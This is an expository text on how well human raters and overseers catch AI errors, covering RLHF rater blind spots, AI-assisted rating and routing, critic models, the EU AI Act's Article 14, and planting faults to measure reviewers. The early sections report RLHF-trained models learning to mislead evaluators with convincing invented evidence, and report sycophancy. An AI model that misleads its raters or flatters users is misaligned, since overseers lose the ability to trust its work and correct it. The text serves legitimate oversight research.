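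Raters miss 60% of the faults in both rows. In the second row, raters who miss the fault choose at random, so the 40% who catch it are enough for training to remove it. Training makes missed faults more common only if they also make answers more attractive. A stray "Regenerate response" doesn't, so training should eliminate it even if few raters notice it. An invented statistic or reference is more dangerous because it can make an answer more attractive. In this example, raters would have to catch more than 44% of the invented statistics for training to reduce them.

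Real answers differ in many ways at once, which can reduce or worsen the problem. Shapira and colleagues show that training does little to amplify a fault that the model almost never produces. They also show that strong training can increase a fault even when faulty answers score lower on average, if a few of them score extremely high.

### Evidence from trained models

OpenAI warned early on that models might learn to write answers that look good but contain errors people consistently overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

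After the model was trained, people approved more of its work, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers and programs they accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. They spent at least as much time as before, so they had not become lazier. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read but, like the silent defects in the previous section, passed the simple tests people wrote to check them.

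When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people much less often, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself. The experiment was limited, though, because participants had little time and the reward for programs came from two simple tests used in place of human judgment.

Developers may not notice the problem if similar raters also test the model. Many developers compare their models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. If those users overlook the same faults as the raters who trained the model, a more convincing wrong answer will count as progress in both training and testing.

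Much of the later work concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues compared the scores that reward models gave to agreement and correction. Agreement often scored higher, and the size of the gap predicted whether optimization would make a model more sycophantic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a well-known example from April 2025. After an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." A rater may see that an answer is too agreeable and like it anyway, so sycophancy isn't always a fault that raters missed.

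### Raters who defend the wrong answer

Developers could ask raters to explain their choices, hoping to make them check more carefully. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that people will readily explain choices they never made. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and justified each choice on the next page. Four times per participant, that page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one.

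Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The page didn't show the original pair again, so participants had to rely on memory. Their original choices may have been right, since Wu made the swaps afterward. But the experiment shows that a sensible written reason is poor evidence that a rater examined both answers.

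Wu also trained two small reward models on data in which some of the raters' choices were reversed. Reversing 10% of the choices lowered the usual accuracy measure by only 0.9 points in one model, too little for most developers to notice. Which choices were reversed mattered more than how many. Reversing the 30% between the most closely matched answers nearly eliminated the models' ability to tell better answers from worse ones, while reversing the 30% where the better answer was clearest reduced it much less. Raters probably also make most of their mistakes on close comparisons.

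### When AI help makes raters miss more

As models' answers get longer and harder to check, developers may want to give raters an AI assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for both people and AI, so errors were much more common than in everyday use.

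Three people answered each question without help, and three others answered it with each of two kinds of help. The researchers used the most common answer in each group of three as that group's answer.

- **Top-N assistance:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and the rater decided.
- **Iterative subtask delegation:** Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The rater could change these and had to supply the rest.

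Shi and colleagues measured raters' accuracy separately for questions the model got wrong and questions it got right when it answered alone:

q0 = probability that the raters are right when the model is wrong

q1 = probability that the raters are right when the model is right

Raters' overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy when the model is wrong (q0) and when it is right, weighted by how often each case occurs, as in Park and Levine's formula for lie detection. If raters are meant to correct the model, q0 is the relevant measure.

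| Raters' help | Model used for comparison | q0 | q1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 36.7% | About 76% | 62.5% |
| Top-N | Sonnet | 20.6% | About 84% | 61.7% |
| None | Gemini | 36.2% | About 78% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 21.8% | About 89% | 64.5% |

Sonnet's suggestions barely changed raters' overall accuracy because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. Raters working alone would answer about 127 of those correctly, but raters with Sonnet's suggestions would answer only about 71, or 44% fewer. The assisted raters would get about 48 more of the other questions right, but Sonnet had already answered those correctly, so these gains would not correct any of its errors.

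Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational and doesn't establish that the help caused the difference. They ran the three conditions as separate online studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups could have differed in skill or effort. On the robot tasks, only 11 people worked without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted groups.

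The results also varied by task. On questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On factual questions that require a web search, Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps because Sonnet had no search tool when it made its suggestions, while unassisted raters may have looked things up.

Still, the raters' behaviour makes it plausible that the help misled them. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another suggestion on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time for judging deception and 16% for judging which reply a user had preferred. They would have done better by choosing at random. They didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so either its reasons for the wrong answer must have been persuasive or the raters found that answer tempting on their own.

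With subtasks, raters often had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them. The raters were then mostly reviewing Gemini's work, like the developers who approve a coding agent's plan.

In one example, a chatbot contradicted itself. A user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and it answered "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked directly about their gender, it replied that it had no information. All three unassisted raters called this reply deceptive, which matched the answer key. Sonnet's suggestions included a reason for each side, but two of the three raters who saw them decided that the reply was honest.

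Raters' attitudes may also affect how often they defer to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who liked AI less reviewed its labels more accurately because they corrected more of its mistakes. However, this result excludes more than half of the participants, who had not answered the survey about attitudes.

### Different mistakes, but no way to tell whose

Raters working without help were about as accurate as the models but made different mistakes. They were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

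A second model would add less to the first than people do. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation between raters' errors and either model's was about 0.41. In all eight sets of questions, people correctly answered some that both models missed.

The 78.0% probably exaggerates what people can contribute, because it includes lucky guesses. If every question had two possible answers, coin tosses would correctly answer about half of the questions Sonnet missed, so perfect routing between Sonnet and the coin would score about 83% without any human knowledge. About half of the questions in the study did have only two answers. Unassisted raters scored 46% to 47% on the two-answer test questions about deception and preferred replies, slightly worse than chance. They did show knowledge on other tasks, correctly answering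 about 85% of the robot tasks and 80% of the factual questions, which had no list of answers to guess from.

To benefit from people's corrections, developers need a rule for deciding when to believe the raters instead of the model. Shi and colleagues call this routing. The accuracy of a router is:

model's accuracy + model errors it corrects − correct model answers it replaces with errors

Most of their routers compared the model's confidence with the raters', or used the raters' judgments whenever the model's confidence was low. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and other settings. Even with the best rule for each combination, the router averaged 0.3 points lower than the better of the model and the raters on that task.

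That standard is demanding because a developer wouldn't know in advance which source would be better. Over all the test questions, Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and the best router combining Sonnet with unassisted raters scored 68.0%. Perfect routing would have scored 79.1%, so the router achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

The main problem was that confidence is a weak guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among raters, where chance would be 50%. One router chose the raters on 83 questions where a simpler rule had chosen Sonnet, which corrected 17 errors and introduced 16 new ones.

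Confidence is least useful when the model is consistently wrong. In 39 cases, all three raters correctly refused an unsafe robot task, but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The router treated this as a tie and used Sonnet's answer. Another router, built for Gemini, never chose the raters' answers, so it missed all 418 corrections they could have made.

### Evidence without a verdict

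Routing has worked better for checking facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the raters' majority vote 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters 71.3%. Letting the raters decide just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

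The researchers then tried giving raters nine kinds of help with these difficult sentences. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from web pages, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and stayed about the same where it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%.

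Some of the last gain may have come from practice, because the raters with the quotations worked later than those without them. In another round, more experienced raters working without help brought the system to 90.3%. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

This result suggests that raters should see evidence they can check, but it may not hold for other tasks. Raters can use a quotation to settle whether a sentence is true, but they may have nothing comparable for judging whether a chatbot's message is deceptive. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on a wider range of questions and gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone.

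In the same study, raters saw an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. So AI suggestions don't always make people catch fewer errors, even if they mainly help when the AI is right.

Shi and colleagues suggest testing evidence-only help on their safety tasks. They also suggest asking raters to decide before seeing any advice, although deciding first did not help the doctors in the heart-sound study.

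### Critics that point out faults

An AI critic reads an existing answer and lists what might be wrong with it, so that raters know where to look. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid programmers planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and noted what they had done. The programmers then rated critiques of the code, and OpenAI used their ratings to train the critic by RLHF.

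Raters usually have to guess whether a critique is right, which could reward critics for sounding convincing. In this case, the raters knew of at least one real bug and could check whether the critique had found it. Training without planted bugs produced a much worse critic.

CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than programmers who reviewed the code themselves. The programmers came from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They typically had five years' experience with the language and spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the programmers' shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their specialist knowledge.

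CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT's existing training data. The researchers ran it on answers that a rater had called flawless, then asked people to review the ones it criticised. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that it had found a serious problem. Second raters who looked at "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's performance, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had already criticised. Reviewers may also have believed some false criticisms. Even so, the raters had evidently missed many serious faults, and each miss trained the reward model to treat a faulty answer as flawless.

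CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial objections much more often than people did. Programmers who edited its critiques removed some of these false alarms, and the edited critiques covered about as many real problems as the originals.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a weaker AI model to criticise a stronger one's work. They reason that criticising is easier than solving the task or choosing the right answer.

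In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them, so the judge hears the case against each answer. Jain and colleagues included a simple version in their fact-checking study, with one argument for each side. The arguments neither helped nor misled the raters, who may have ignored them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more encouraging about human judges. People who followed a debate corrected some of their earlier judgments, and those who were very confident afterwards were more often right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weaker AI judges too, but it tests how well their verdicts work as training rewards. It also cites 2025 research that compared several oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best, but every method became less successful as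 the supervised AI grew stronger.

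## The European law that requires human oversight

European law will soon make human oversight compulsory for some uses of AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them.

### What Article 14 requires

The Act classes two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Software that ranks job applicants and many diagnostic aids would normally be high-risk, but using a chatbot to write a journal article or a billing function would not.

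Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Experiments described in earlier sections tested similar abilities:

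| What the overseer must be able to do | What happened in an experiment |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Only 6 of 48 people mentioned unprompted that their heart-sound aid had become less reliable |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Programmers who knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions still left 61% of silent defects in place |
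| Interpret the output correctly | Explaining an AI's biased predictions raised clinicians' accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9% |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of an aid's wrong suggestions and wrongly changed about 20% of the right ones |
| Stop the system | Testers refused 13.6% of a coding agent's clearly dangerous commands |

None of these people had trained as overseers under the Act, and the more experienced radiologists did better.

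A provider can easily supply a stop button or a way to reject a recommendation, but these help only if the overseer notices that something is wrong. The overseer must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, but people can know about a bias and still show it. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many outputs one person has to check or for how long, unlike the European rules for airport screeners.

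Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to test whether oversight works. If overseers had completed a course on automation bias and then caught 5% of the system's errors, the provider could point out that it had enabled them to do everything on the list. A regulator could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system whose errors they nearly always miss. How strict the law is will depend largely on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively".

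### Two people for each match

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with those in a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each verifier misses 40% of wrong matches. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same wrong match 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). More generally, if *m* is each person's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors:

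share of wrong matches that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If the two verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 28% of wrong matches get through. If they always make the same mistakes, the second verifier adds nothing and 40% get through. Requiring two confirmations also blocks more correct matches. If each verifier independently rejects 5% of correct matches, together they reject almost 10%.

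The rule therefore works best when the verifiers are likely to make different mistakes. But recital 73, an introductory note to the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), allows both verifiers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, who may already believe the match is right.

Two overseers may also each leave the work to the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework for planning oversight to a hiring system, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between its two official overseers and that the organisation needed to define their roles more clearly.

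The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### A later start

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
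|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason the regulation gives is delays in preparing technical standards, which are meant to give providers practical ways to meet their obligations. National authorities were also late in setting up the bodies that will assess compliance.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring system introduced in November 2027 for years without having to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

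The European Union also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems and not just high-risk ones. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The duty no longer requires a particular result, much as Article 14 covers what overseers are enabled to do and not how many errors they catch.

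### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that because everyone assumes they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

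To illustrate the second flaw, suppose an algorithm gets 100 of every 1,000 benefit decisions wrong, and an agency would accept no more than 50 errors. If the agency assumes its staff will catch 60 of the errors, it expects 40 to remain and adopts the algorithm. If staff catch only 20, 80 people get a wrong decision from a system the agency would have rejected if it had known. The staff still correct some errors, but their presence makes the algorithm look safer than it is.

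Staff may also change decisions that were right. Green cites evidence that people who override algorithms often make the decisions worse. In the benefits example, if staff wrongly changed 5% of the 900 correct decisions, they would add 45 errors, for a total of 125, compared with 100 without overseers. With a catch rate of 20%, staff would reduce the total only if they wrongly changed fewer than about 2.2% of the correct decisions. A law that requires only that people be able to override a system does not address this risk.

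Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who usually have to show that oversight has failed.

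Waiting for evidence can also do harm. If officials working without the algorithm got 150 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the overseen algorithm, with 125 errors, would still be an improvement. An agency could argue this under Green's proposal, but it would need to measure all three error rates first. A short trial might also overstate the catch rate, since overseers may check less carefully after months of using a system that is usually right.

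Green wrote about governments, but Article 14 also covers private employers and banks. A bank's lending system has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, though a regulator could still demand evidence that the bank's overseers catch errors.

### Who gets the blame

Green also warns that oversight rules can shift blame from the agencies and companies responsible for an algorithm to the person overseeing it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

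Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Maintenance staff had accidentally left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. This cut off the backup supply, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators also had to infer the water level in an important tank from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

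The *Los Angeles Times* reported that investigators blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error". Elish acknowledges that the operators made it much worse. But the designers had built a control room that misled them, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

An overseer under Article 14 could end up in a similar position. If a doctor took a course on automation bias and later accepted a wrong suggestion, the hospital could say the doctor had known the risk. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

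However, Article 14 doesn't make the individual overseer liable. It mainly requires the provider to design the system so that oversight can work. A doctor accused of negligence might even cite it in their defence, arguing that the provider had supplied a system whose errors nobody could reasonably have spotted. Whether overseers become crumple zones will depend more on employers, the press and the courts than on the article's wording.

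### An experiment with wrong marks

In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou calls the promise that a human will check the AI's work "the standard reassurance". *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested that promise with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Annex III covers education, so a system that actually graded students would probably have to meet Article 14.

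Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was three points too low. For others, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the suggestion was three points too high. The researchers also randomly varied whether they told teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI.

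| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Three points too high | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who accepted the suggestion would end up three points off the fair mark. On average, teachers removed only about a third to a half of the error, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out.

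When the suggested mark was too low, which would hurt the student, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The difference was 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, and about 14% in the simple averages. When the mark was too high, whether they thought it came from an AI made no significant difference.

It isn't clear why. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. But they also found that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders whether the mark was too high or too low, and this is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings may partly reflect a wish to justify that choice.

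The effect of the AI label was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. The groups' results overlap, so this doesn't show that the effect differs between them. Still, the results don't support the idea that an organisation can solve the problem by choosing overseers who are good with computers.

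The results also show why counting overrides is a poor measure of oversight. A teacher who raises the mark from 5 to 6 has overruled the AI, but the student still gets two points too few. In an organisation's records, this would look like successful human intervention.

The experiment has limits as a test of oversight. Each teacher marked only one exercise, for an imaginary student. The AI's suggestion was always wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have overridden a correct one. Without the list of right and wrong answers, teachers might have deferred to the AI more or relied more on their own judgment.

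### Reasons other than catching errors

The "fair" mark in the experiment was based only on correct answers. Some teachers disagreed with this standard and wrote that they also consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. One asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. A teacher who left an overly generous mark in place may have seen that it was too high and decided to be kind.

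This is one reason people defend human oversight even if overseers miss many errors. An official with discretion can consider circumstances that a system ignores. Defenders also argue that it is undignified for a machine alone to decide something important about a person's life, and that due process requires a chance to contest the decision before somebody who can change it. Naming an overseer also makes clear who is accountable for the outcome.

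These arguments are strongest when the overseer considers each case. Someone who approves hundreds of decisions without reading them gives the people affected little dignity and no real hearing. Naming that person as accountable could create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

Appeals avoid part of the problem because the person affected can point out the error, so the official no longer has to spot a rare mistake among hundreds of sound decisions. A rejected applicant who knows that the system has confused them with somebody else can tell the official where to look, much as an airline's lawyers told the judge that the cases cited against it didn't exist.

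But appeals can only supplement routine checks, because people mainly appeal against decisions that hurt them. A student who got an 8 but should have received a 5 is unlikely to complain, and applicants may never learn that a system ranked them too low. The Greek experiment also suggests that a teacher might defend a harsh mark more readily against a student's challenge because an AI gave it.

### Guidance on measuring oversight

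Article 14 contains no test of oversight, so any requirement to measure it would probably have to come from guidance, technical standards or regulators' interpretation of the law. The 2026 amendments direct the Commission to issue guidelines on several articles, including Article 14. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through the article paragraph by paragraph.

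Gaube and colleagues link oversight more directly to results. They define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and organisations using their planning template specify measurable outcomes, such as fewer errors. The template also covers oversight at several levels. For example, a radiologist might correct individual reports while a safety officer checks results from many patients for signs that the system is getting worse. The safety officer could notice a pattern even if no single error looked suspicious.

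The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities and missing support, but they did not test whether using it reduces harm. The template is voluntary, but a regulator could require providers to report how often, under normal working conditions, trained overseers catch known errors and how often they wrongly change correct outputs.

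## Designing review around expected misses

Organisations that check AI output could plant faults in it to estimate how many errors their overseers miss. American airports began doing something similar with baggage screeners in 1999. A screener can work for years without seeing a real bomb, so the X-ray machine sometimes adds a picture of one to an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it. This method, called threat image projection, gives the airport a rough idea of how much its screeners miss. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to find out how many errors overseers catch.

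### False threats in real luggage

The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later* (Schwaninger and Wales) cites a 1964 discussion of it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In the airport version, software keeps a library of X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs, and inserts one into the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software inserted it. If so, the picture disappears and the screener examines the bag again; otherwise, staff search the bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger) adds that a message also appears when a screener fails to report an inserted threat in time.

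At many European airports, screeners who catch too few fake threats must take extra training and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

The early American system had about 200 pictures. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the government switched it off after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because screeners might mistake a false threat for a real one and cause delays and panic. The government began restoring it in October 2003, with 2,400 pictures. At first the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did not plan to judge individual screeners by their scores, but security directors at over 60% of the airports GAO surveyed were already doing so or planned to. TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, a page archived in 2009, describes the tests as a way to evaluate individuals.

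### What the scores measure

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examined whether people who spot false threats also spot real ones. The researchers took four years of results from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million false threats and 728 screeners, and compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their luggage.

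Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those who were better at catching false threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it for each standard deviation in their score. For a typical screener, scoring one standard deviation higher would mean finding about 85% of the items instead of 79%. But screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the real items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many weapons they would miss.

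A screener who sees only a few false threats may also get a good score by luck. Buser and colleagues therefore calculated the scores' reliability, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in ability. It increases with the number of false threats:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is the factor by which the number of false threats increases. If 100 false threats give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give 0.82 and 400 give 0.90. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a screener's score has consequences. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 false threats in six months, or about 7,400 bags at this airport. By the last six months of the study, most screeners were scoring so well that they were hard to tell apart, and more than 80% had not seen enough false threats to reach 0.8.

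The system doesn't measure false alarms properly either. Screeners reject many bags for good reasons other than weapons, such as oversized bottles, and the machine counts all rejections together. The airport therefore can't tell whether a screener with a high score is good at spotting weapons or just stops a lot of bags.

### Whether screeners improve

Catch rates at this airport rose over the four years. Experience and training may explain the increase, but screeners may also have learned to recognise the pictures. An average screener saw about 345 false threats every six months, or about 2,760 in four years. The images came from two libraries of about 1,000 pictures, which showed each object from four angles. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures each year, but screeners would still have seen many of the same guns and bombs repeatedly.

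Some pictures are also obviously fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images and found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share of unrealistic images was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was inside a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

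The laboratory evidence is more encouraging. As described earlier, scattering practice targets through a search task helped people find rare targets of the same kind. Becker and colleagues tested why, and concluded that the practice targets helped by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. But they added 50 practice targets to 250 ordinary displays, so a quarter of all displays contained a target. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, only 2.9% of bags contained a false threat. That may be too few to make threats seem common enough, since people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment missed 31% of targets at a prevalence of 2%.

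False threats could even make screeners less careful about real ones. A screener who has only ever seen false bombs may relax when the machine indicates that a suspicious shape isn't one of its own pictures, although this is when the bag most needs a search. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests as well.

### Planted faults in AI output

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, an organisation could take AI outputs that experts have found sound and change one detail in each, such as a dose or a reference. It would mix these with the reviewers' ordinary work and tell each reviewer after every decision whether the output contained a planted error.

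Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted faults. Their estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 72%. If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

The catch rate can then be used to estimate how many real faults got through. If the same reviewers found 18 real faults over that period:

total real faults = faults found / catch rate = 18 / 0.6 = 30

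About 12 faults therefore went unnoticed, or anywhere from 7 to 21 if the catch rate lies between 72% and 46%.

This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If reviewers catch 60% of planted faults but only 40% of real ones, the 18 real faults they found came from a total of 45, and 27 got through instead of 12. People who invent faults for a test are likely to make them too easy, as the airport pictures show. A journal could instead plant invented references that its reviewers had previously missed, but these would tend to be too hard to find. A mixture of faults from corrections, complaints and routine checks would be closer to what reviewers normally face.

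The organisation also has to plant several kinds of fault, because practice on one kind doesn't help people find another. But Becker and colleagues found a small benefit even for a type of target that made up only a fifth of those used in practice, so adding a few invented statistics to the planted references might be enough to keep reviewers looking for both.

The most serious danger is that a planted fault leaves the review process. A fake bomb image appears only on the screener's monitor, but a wrong dose in a patient's report could reach a pharmacy. It is safest to plant the fault only in the reviewer's copy and to release the original whatever the reviewer decides. Before phoning the patient or otherwise acting on the fault, the reviewer must also learn that it was planted. When raters' judgments train a model, developers have to keep the planted answers out of the training data or label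 them correctly.

Planted faults also take up reviewers' time and may annoy them, especially if they are volunteers. The NeurIPS conference could limit the burden by planting one invented reference in each of about 216 submissions, or 1% of the total. That would be enough to estimate, to within about seven percentage points, how often at least one reviewer notices. It couldn't score individual reviewers, because each reads only a few papers, which might make the test easier for them to accept. Experience at the American airports suggests that managers will use such scores to judge individuals if they can, even when the scores are based on too few tests to be fair.

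Finally, the organisation needs to track how often reviewers reject sound outputs. In the more realistic experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, students searched simulated mammograms for tumours. Either two students searched each image, or one student did and used the time saved to look at extra images with known tumours. The known tumours raised the catch rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. If reviewers of AI output reacted the same way, a higher score on planted faults might just mean they had become more suspicious of everything.

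### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes, as with two people verifying a face match. If each catches 40% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they catch only 52%, and in both cases the second reviewer can add false alarms to the first's.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how much a second person helps. In Wolfe's studies of rare targets, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than individuals. It also describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different kind. This suggests asking one reviewer to check only the references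 in an AI-written report and the other only the numbers, rather than asking both to look for anything wrong.

Each of two reviewers may also try less hard because they expect the other to catch what they miss. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. If knowing about the second reviewer made each person's catch rate fall from 40% to 22.5%, the pair would catch only 40% between them, the same as one reviewer working alone.

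Responsibility seems to spread in this way when people check each other's work. Most of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed held authors, not reviewers, responsible for accurate references, so many reviewers presumably rely on someone else having checked them. Gaube and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning oversight tasks to particular people. The survey doesn't measure how much less effort people make when they know a colleague will also check. An organisation could measure this by planting faults and telling some reviewers that they are the only check and others that somebody else will look too.

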